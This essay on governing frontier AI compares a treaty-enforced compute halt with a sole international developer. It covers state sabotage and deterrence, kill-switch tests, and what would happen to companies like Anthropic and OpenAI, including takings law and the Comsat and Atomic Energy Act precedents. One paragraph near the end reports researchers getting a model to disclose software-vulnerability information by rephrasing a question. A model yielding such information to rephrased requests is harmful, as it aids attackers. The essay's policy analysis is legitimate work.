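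The sabotage would start with spying and escalate. Hackers or bribed employees might then spoil a training run by altering its data or making chips fail more often. If that did not work, a government could openly launch a cyberattack on the data centre's cooling or power supply, then bomb the data centre, and finally threaten targets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues think the defender would have trouble preventing any of this. Air defences cannot currently protect a data centre from hypersonic missiles, and an underground one would take three to five times as long to build and might cost several hundred billion dollars.

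In this account, a project with a large lead is an obvious target. Hendrycks and colleagues direct most of their criticism at an American project, and mention a "CERN for AI" only as a less popular version of the same strategy. An international project that included both the United States and China would be less likely to provoke either of them. Intelsat for AGI would begin without China, so to China it would look much like an American project. Forethought itself lists cyberattacks and strikes on data centres among the threats that other countries could make if the United States tried to build AGI alone.

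According to Barnett and Scher, successful deterrence requires governments to agree on which actions would trigger an attack and to be able to detect those actions. Governments must also be able and willing to carry out the threat, and the other side must believe them. Barnett and Scher question whether sabotage would work repeatedly and whether leaders would order it. Sabotage is also easier if dangerous AI needs very large training runs. If a few chips were enough, attackers might not know what to target.

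Secrecy also weakens deterrence. Hendrycks and colleagues favor covert attacks because training runs often go wrong anyway, so the victim might blame a software fault. But a victim who blames a fault will repair it and try again. To deter anyone, attackers have to make their responsibility reasonably clear, which brings back the risk of retaliation.

A compute limit in a treaty would help, because everyone would know which activity could provoke an attack. Hendrycks and colleagues are sceptical of voluntary moratoriums, but they want inspections and jointly controlled off-switches to make the standoff safer. They do not expect the standoff to last for decades. With a fixed limit, their arrangement would resemble MIRI's treaty, which also relies on threats of force between governments.

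A version of the same idea in which several states share control would add a sole developer, an international organisation that would gather most advanced chips at a few known sites and do the dangerous work there. Any large enough minority of member countries, perhaps 30%, could switch the sites off. If someone took over the organisation and ignored the shutdown, a powerful state could bomb a site, so members would build the sites far from cities.

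Compared with Forethought's plan, this would give many more governments a way to stop the developer, including China if it joined. Some of them might shut it down to extract money or favours. A shutdown would be expensive, but easier to reverse than the creation of a system that nobody could stop. The switches would not work on chips outside the organisation's sites unless those chips had switches too. Only countries with the necessary missiles would have the option to bomb.

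### A major power opens an undeclared data centre

Suppose China builds a secret data centre with the capacity of 100,000 H100s, and American intelligence identifies it on the day it opens. Hendrycks and colleagues think satellites can easily detect undeclared data centres. Koopmanschap and Barten agree that a site this large would be hard to hide, but do not rule out that it could be done. The fastest-built frontier data centre so far took about four months, so with better luck the Americans would have noticed this one during construction.

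Under MIRI's treaty, the site is already illegal because nobody is monitoring it. The United States asks for an explanation, and China has five days to give one. In that time the data centre could complete a training run of

100,000 × (4 × 10¹⁴) × 432,000 ≈ 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP,

which is 17 times the limit. A run of this size is unlikely to be catastrophic with known methods, since companies have trained larger models, but the Americans cannot be sure which methods China is using. At 10²⁷ FLOP, the figure used earlier to illustrate a dangerous run, China would need about 290 days.

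China then vetoes the inspection. The veto suggests that something is wrong, and the United States can impose sanctions and persuade chip suppliers to stop deliveries. Neither is likely to close the site quickly. If the training continues, American leaders have to decide whether to sabotage or bomb a data centre in a country with nuclear weapons. China promised in the treaty not to retaliate against a proper attack, but would probably deny that this one was proper.

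If the same data centre were in a country without a veto or nuclear weapons, the United States and China could agree on an inspection, and the host would have 24 hours to admit the inspectors. If the host refused, it would face both powers together.

Now suppose Intelsat for AGI exists and China has not joined. Opening the data centre breaks no rule, because a non-member loses its good standing only if it attacks a member or tries to train a model above 10²⁷ FLOP without permission. The project may still ask China to prove it is not attempting such a run, since a country in good standing must be able to show this. If China refuses, members can vote to exclude it from AI trade.

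The project could also stay ahead. With runs ten times larger, it could have a better model than China's by the time the Chinese run finished, without any bombing. This is the best argument for relying on a lead. But the weaker Chinese model might still escape from its developers or help someone make a biological weapon. To prevent that, the project or its members would have to sabotage the run, which raises the same risk of war as under MIRI's treaty.

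If Chinese leaders believed the project was about to build a superintelligence that the United States could control, they might attack its data centres pre-emptively. They would have no such project to fear if both sides obeyed a halt.

| | States enforce a halt | The project relies on its lead |
|---|---|---|
| Warning time | Months if someone notices the construction, otherwise 7 hours to the legal limit and 290 days to 10²⁷ FLOP | Months if someone notices the construction, otherwise 290 days to the legal limit |
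| Responses | Questions, sanctions, withheld chips, sabotage, bombing | Exclusion from AI trade, staying ahead, sabotage, and whatever member states do themselves |
| Greatest risk of war | When sanctions fail and the training continues | When outsiders think the project is about to gain lasting dominance |

Under either model, limits are easier to enforce against a weak violator than a strong one. A capability lead for the body gives governments one more peaceful option against a strong violator, but it also gives that country a reason to attack.

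### Testing the switches and the lead

The United States and China could test shared kill switches before signing any treaty. Each would install one in a single working data centre and let the other country trigger it without notice. Engineers at the site would then try to restart the chips. If that took months, switches could replace many of the threats in Article XII, at least for declared sites. If it took a few days, governments would still have to rely on sanctions and force.

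A similar exercise could test sabotage. One team would defend a copy of a large training cluster while another tried to ruin its runs, first with human hackers and then with the best available AI. The defenders would repair each weakness before the next attempt. If the attackers kept succeeding, the results would answer part of Barnett and Scher's doubt and show how much a lead in AI adds to sabotage. If they succeeded once and then kept failing, neither states nor a sole developer could count on sabotage to stop a determined government.

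Rivals' models keep catching up with those of leading developers, which already provides evidence about how long a lead lasts. Researchers could record how long rivals take to catch up after unusually large training runs. If rivals regularly needed a year or more to match a tenfold advantage, Forethought's project could expect useful pauses. If they needed only a few months, the project would have to use its members' sanctions and threats almost as soon as it paused.

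The United States and China could test whether a government would accept a penalty it had the power to block, which no exercise can show. They could start with a small agreement, such as advance notice of large training runs, and attach a modest fine for breaking it. If either country paid after being caught, that would be better evidence for enforcement by states than anything in the record of Iran or Iraq.

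## What would happen to existing frontier AI companies

A sole-developer mandate would outlaw the main business of some of the world's most valuable companies. Anthropic went public in November 2026 at a valuation reportedly of $1.5 trillion (Krudy, 2026, *Anthropic IPO prices above expectations, markets steady ahead of debut*). Investors reportedly valued OpenAI at $1.25 trillion (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*). Google and Meta develop frontier models inside larger businesses, so their AI divisions have no separate market price.

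Anthropic's annualized revenue was about $81 billion at the end of October (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026*, 2026). OpenAI's revenue grew by nearly 50% in the third quarter, to $10 billion (The Straits Times, *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion*, 2026). Its annualized revenue then levelled off at about $50 billion (EconoTimes, *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November*, 2026).

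Anthropic has also committed $900.9 billion to purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, and expects to incur $451.6 billion of that by the end of 2030, or about $108 billion a year if spread evenly. If a ban stopped its sales from growing, its revenue would not cover the computing, let alone the staff. It had $131 billion in hand before the share sale (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*), and the sale raised another $81 billion, so it could make up the difference for a few years. But it would probably try to cancel contracts, which would pass some of the loss on to cloud companies and chipmakers.

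Far fewer people are involved than these sums suggest: around 5,000 technical staff at all the leading companies, by MIRI's estimate.

### Five possible fates

Supporters of a sole developer have not agreed on what to do with existing frontier AI companies. There are five main possibilities, and a treaty could combine them.

| Fate | Who owns the weights | Who employs the researchers | Current customers | The company's likely response |
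|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier work closes | The company keeps its existing models | The company, on narrower work, though many would leave | Keep today's models, without major upgrades | Resists |
| Contractor to the body | The body owns new models, and the company probably keeps old ones | The company | Buy new models from the body | Cooperates if it expects to win the contract |
| Frontier division merges into the body | The body | The body | Stay with the company or move to the body, depending on the deal | Depends on the price and on whether rivals must join |
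| Government takes models and data centres, and pays | The body | Whoever the researchers choose | Depend on the body to continue the service | Resists, then sues over the price |
| Shareholder without votes | The body | The body or its contractor | Buy from the body | Cooperates if the shares look valuable |

Having to stop frontier development might not ruin the existing companies. MAGIC would not restrict narrow systems, and a company could also keep selling the general models it already had. MIRI cites an estimate that developers had trained about 30 models with more than 10²⁵ FLOP by 2025. Under a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, only the body could lawfully train another, so the owners of those models would no longer have to spend heavily to keep up with one another. But once the body offered something better, they would lose customers to it and could not lawfully match it. In Mowshowitz's reading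 of its share prospectus, Anthropic's core plan is to have AI improve AI, which a ban would stop.

Hiring existing companies as contractors would disrupt them least. Intelsat for AGI would own the models, but under Forethought's draft treaty its members could later vote to transfer the intellectual property, and the right to sell products based on it, to a private company. Forethought also expects the project's unusually large training runs to attract companies. But if the project hired only one company, the others would have to stop their frontier work and would have good reason to lobby against the treaty.

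In a merger like the one Brundage proposes, the researchers would work for the body itself. Rival companies that coordinate their work risk breaking antitrust law. The US Defense Production Act protects companies from antitrust suits over voluntary agreements that the president approves, according to LawAI, a legal research institute. This protection could cover joint safety research or an agreed pause, but a full merger would probably need a new law.

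Anthropic's directors have more freedom than most to accept such a deal. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states that the company is a public benefit corporation, which must balance its shareholders' financial interests against its effects on other people and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly. The directors could therefore defend a merger that cost shareholders money. The founders, however, have a reason to resist. They jointly control a special share that carries 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters but no right to profits, so compensation based on economic value would pay them nothing for losing that control.

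### What a forced purchase might cost

If a company refused every offer, a government could take its models and data centres, pay for them and hand them to the body. For Anthropic, suppose that:

- the fair price is the $1.5 trillion valuation from the share sale;
- the company keeps its cash, about $210 billion;
- products it may keep account for 20% of the remaining value, which is only a guess.

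The bill would then be

($1,500 billion − $210 billion) × 0.8 ≈ $1,030 billion.

The three-year budget of the European laboratory described earlier would cover less than 4% of that. The body would also have to take over most of the computing contracts, though it would get the computing capacity in return.

The price depends heavily on the valuation date. Investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, above planned range* (2026). With $131 billion in cash and the same 20%, the bill would have been about $670 billion. A government might try to lower the price by banning frontier work first and buying the company after its shares fall. American courts generally disregard changes in value caused by the taking, so a judge might treat the ban and the purchase as a single plan and ignore the fall in share price.

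Paying the companies for their models would not oblige their researchers to join the international body, because the US Constitution forbids forced labour. Without those researchers, the body could run the existing models but might struggle to build better ones.

Paying in shares would avoid most of the cash cost. Forethought's proposed project would sell non-voting shares to companies worth more than $1 trillion, a threshold Anthropic crossed only after May. A treaty could instead give companies shares in exchange for their models and data centres. In the 1970s, Congress compensated the owners of bankrupt American railways with securities in a new company, Conrail. The Supreme Court allowed this because the owners could sue for cash to cover any shortfall.

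If OpenAI's frontier work is valued at 80% of the company, the total for the two companies is about $2 trillion. For shares to match that total, and to come from the 23% that Forethought proposes selling to outside investors, the whole project would have to be worth nearly $9 trillion. Even without votes, shareholders could lobby governments, and they would lose money whenever the project paused for safety.

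### A compute cap can hurt companies as much as a monopoly

A verifier that issued licences would let companies keep building frontier AI, with more delays and inspectors. MIRI's draft would stop them, because it normally caps training runs at 10²⁴ FLOP. A run of that size takes about 700,000 hours of H100 time at the speed used earlier. At an assumed rent of $2 an hour, the computing for the largest lawful run would cost $1.4 million, even for a company with $900 billion in commitments, mostly for computing.

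The stricter limit on post-training would also stop the company from making large improvements to its existing models. Its researchers could work on permitted uses such as medical diagnosis, but many could not continue in their own field anywhere. If the international body were the sole developer, they could at least apply to work there.

If a company closed its frontier work under a halt, nobody could lawfully build a better model and take its customers, as a sole developer could under a monopoly. The company could also keep a small team together in case governments lifted the ban. But a halt would provide nothing like the contract, merger or shares that a sole developer can offer.

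A halt might also leave shareholders without compensation. *AI Regulation and the Looming Problem of the Takings Clause* (Musser, 2026) describes the tests American courts use to decide whether a regulation amounts to taking property. A rule that removes all of a property's economic value generally counts as a taking. Otherwise, courts consider how much value the owner lost, what investors could reasonably expect, and whether the rule resembles an ordinary seizure. A company under a cap could still sell its existing models, so it would probably have to rely on the second, less predictable test. During the Second World War, the US government closed gold mines to free workers and equipment for other uses, and the Supreme Court later held that the government owed the owners nothing.

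A cap on frontier AI development could destroy most of a company's value at little direct cost to the government, while taking the company's models might cost a trillion dollars. Governments therefore have a financial reason to choose a body that only verifies limits. If they want a sole developer instead, they have a financial reason to ban all other developers and hire the people who leave, rather than buy the companies.

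### Legal powers in the main host countries

The United States could not create an exclusive mandate under existing law. LawAI concluded that even a full licensing system would almost certainly need new legislation. When President Truman seized the country's steel mills during the Korean War, the Supreme Court ruled that he could not do so without authorization from Congress.

The strongest existing power is probably the Defense Production Act. In February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use it to obtain Claude without Anthropic's restrictions on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, explains that the act lets the president require companies to accept contracts and allocate materials, services and facilities. The government has a better case when it demands an existing product on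 new terms than when it demands a new product, such as a retrained model. But courts have rarely tested these broader powers. Hegseth's department eventually designated Anthropic a supply chain risk instead, according to jhallard, in *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* suggests that a president could use the same act to direct so much computing power to a government project that nobody else could train a frontier model. It acknowledges that lawyers disagree about whether this would work. The act also expires unless Congress renews it, and the extension in force when Rozenshtein wrote ran only through September 2026.

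Compensation is the main constitutional obstacle to taking ownership of AI companies. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed that the government take half the stock of the major AI companies as a one-time tax. Half of Anthropic's stock would be worth $750 billion. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Bernie Sanders' Dangerous and Unconstitutional Plan to Expropriate AI Firms* (2026) argues that this would be expropriation even if it is called a tax, and that the government would have to pay for the stock. A voluntary transfer would avoid the problem. Sam Altman reportedly suggested that leading AI companies give 5% of their equity to US sovereign funds (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government a stake*). Either plan would make the US government a shareholder, and it would still have to agree to transfer anything to an international body.

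Musser explains that companies protect model weights mainly as trade secrets, because copyright requires a human author and patents do not fit weights well. The US Supreme Court ruled in 1984 that trade secrets can count as property that the government must pay for. It also accepted a system in which companies first went to arbitration over the price. A law that set up a sole developer could copy that system, making a dispute over money less likely to stop the transfer of weights. Governments can sometimes take property without payment in an emergency, but that exception would be hard to use for a transfer that took years to plan.

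Britain, where Google DeepMind has its headquarters, has more discretion over how much to pay for a company it takes over. The European Convention on Human Rights protects property, but when Britain nationalised the failing bank Northern Rock in 2008, the shareholders received nothing and lost their legal challenges. China's constitution allows the state to take private property in the public interest, with compensation, and a Chinese company would have little chance of resisting a decision by the country's leaders.

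The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* warns that security officials in the United States and China may decide that national control is the only safe option. If the labs were nationalized, an international body would have to bargain with governments, which might be less willing to sell than shareholders.

Foreign shareholders could bring separate claims under investment treaties, many of which let investors take a government to international arbitration if it expropriates their investments. The United States has no such treaty with Britain or China, but its trade agreements with Singapore and South Korea include similar rights. Newer agreements usually don't count ordinary regulation in the public interest as expropriation, so a cap would be less vulnerable to these claims than a seizure. Members of the new body could also agree to block claims by their own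 investors.

Limits on where researchers may work next, such as the non-compete clauses that Hausenloy and colleagues want for MAGIC's scientists, would also face obstacles in local law. California, where Anthropic and OpenAI are based, refuses to enforce most such clauses, and China limits them to two years and requires employers to pay the workers they bind. Governments would probably need new laws restricting the work itself, regardless of employer.

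### Two American precedents

The US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 created a national monopoly by giving a federal commission ownership of bomb material and the plants that made it. The Act provided compensation for people whose property or patents it took. The commission hired outside organisations to do much of the work. General Electric ran the plutonium plants at Hanford, and the University of California ran the Los Alamos weapons laboratory. In 1954 Congress let private companies own reactors under licence.

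This shows that a government can own a dangerous technology while contractors operate it. But the plants were already under government control, so Congress did not have to buy out trillion-dollar companies or find a new supplier for their customers.

Communications satellites are a closer match, because private companies had already invested in them. The telephone company AT&T launched its Telstar satellite in 1962. That year Congress created a private company, Comsat, to handle international satellite links for the United States. When Comsat sold shares in 1964, the public bought half and telecommunications companies bought the rest, with AT&T taking more than a quarter of the total. Comsat represented the United States in Intelsat and also managed the network.

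AT&T accepted a smaller role in satellites and became a large shareholder in Comsat, the company that took over the work. It did better than AI companies would under Forethought's plan, because the telecommunications companies elected six of Comsat's fifteen directors. AT&T also kept its telephone business, which could use the satellites, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI have no comparable business. Their shareholders also have far more at stake, since Comsat's entire share sale raised only $200 million.

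### Depending on contractors or losing them

A contractor could gain too much influence over the body that hired it. It would know more about its models than the officials supervising it do, and it would usually earn more from a large training run than from a pause. If nobody else could do the work, a threat to dismiss it would not be very credible.

Comsat had some of this power. It was both Intelsat's manager and its largest owner, and it supervised contracts that went mostly to American manufacturers. European members objected. Under the permanent agreement of 1973, management gradually moved to Intelsat's own staff.

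The American nuclear industry has a worse example. Rockwell, which ran the Rocky Flats weapons plant for the government, pleaded guilty in 1992 to environmental crimes there. The Department of Energy, which was supposed to supervise the plant, had been paying Rockwell performance bonuses.

Excluding the companies could be worse if the body lost the people who can manage a frontier training run. Luan thought there were fewer than 150 of them. Some might join a secret project or move to a country outside the treaty. If the body were a weak developer, the ban on everyone else would also have to last longer.

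If the body hired two contractors and had each test the other's models, it would depend less on either. Companies sometimes report on their partners. Fortune (2026) describes media reports that researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, got Anthropic's Fable model to reveal information about software vulnerabilities by rephrasing a question. They told the White House, which then imposed an export control. Fortune could not determine Amazon's motive. Contractors might also agree to overlook each other's faults, so the body would still need its own evaluators, full records of every training run, and the right to move the work elsewhere.

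Employing the researchers directly would remove the contractor's profit motive, but the researchers would bring their habits and loyalties with them. The body could still depend on a small group of former colleagues who all wanted to build the next model. Contracting therefore looks like the better way to start, provided the body learns enough to replace its contractors.

### Finding out which fate is workable

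Before creating a monopoly, governments could test whether the international body would be able to replace a company it hired as a contractor. They could pay two companies to each train a medium-sized model and keep complete records, then ask a separate public team to reproduce the results without the companies' help. If the team succeeded within a few months, a contractor would be replaceable. If it failed, the body would have to employ the original researchers or accept a long dependence on their companies.

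A confidential survey could show whether those researchers would move to an international body, at what pay, and under which restrictions on later work. The answers of the few who have led frontier training runs would matter most. If most of them would not leave their companies but would work on the same project under contract, a merger would lose much of its value.

The courts may clarify what governments would have to pay to take companies' models. Elon Musk's xAI has challenged a California law that makes developers disclose information about their training data, arguing that it takes trade secrets without compensation. A federal court refused to block the law in March 2026 because xAI had not shown that the disclosures threatened any secrets, and the company appealed. A ruling on whether the state must pay for trade secrets would be useful evidence, though the disclosures are much less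 intrusive than handing over a model.

Anthropic's share price can now provide evidence too. If it fell by a third on the day the United States and China announced serious talks on a compute cap, investors would be estimating the damage at about $500 billion, based on the November valuation. If it barely moved, investors either expected the talks to fail or thought the company could do well by selling its existing models.
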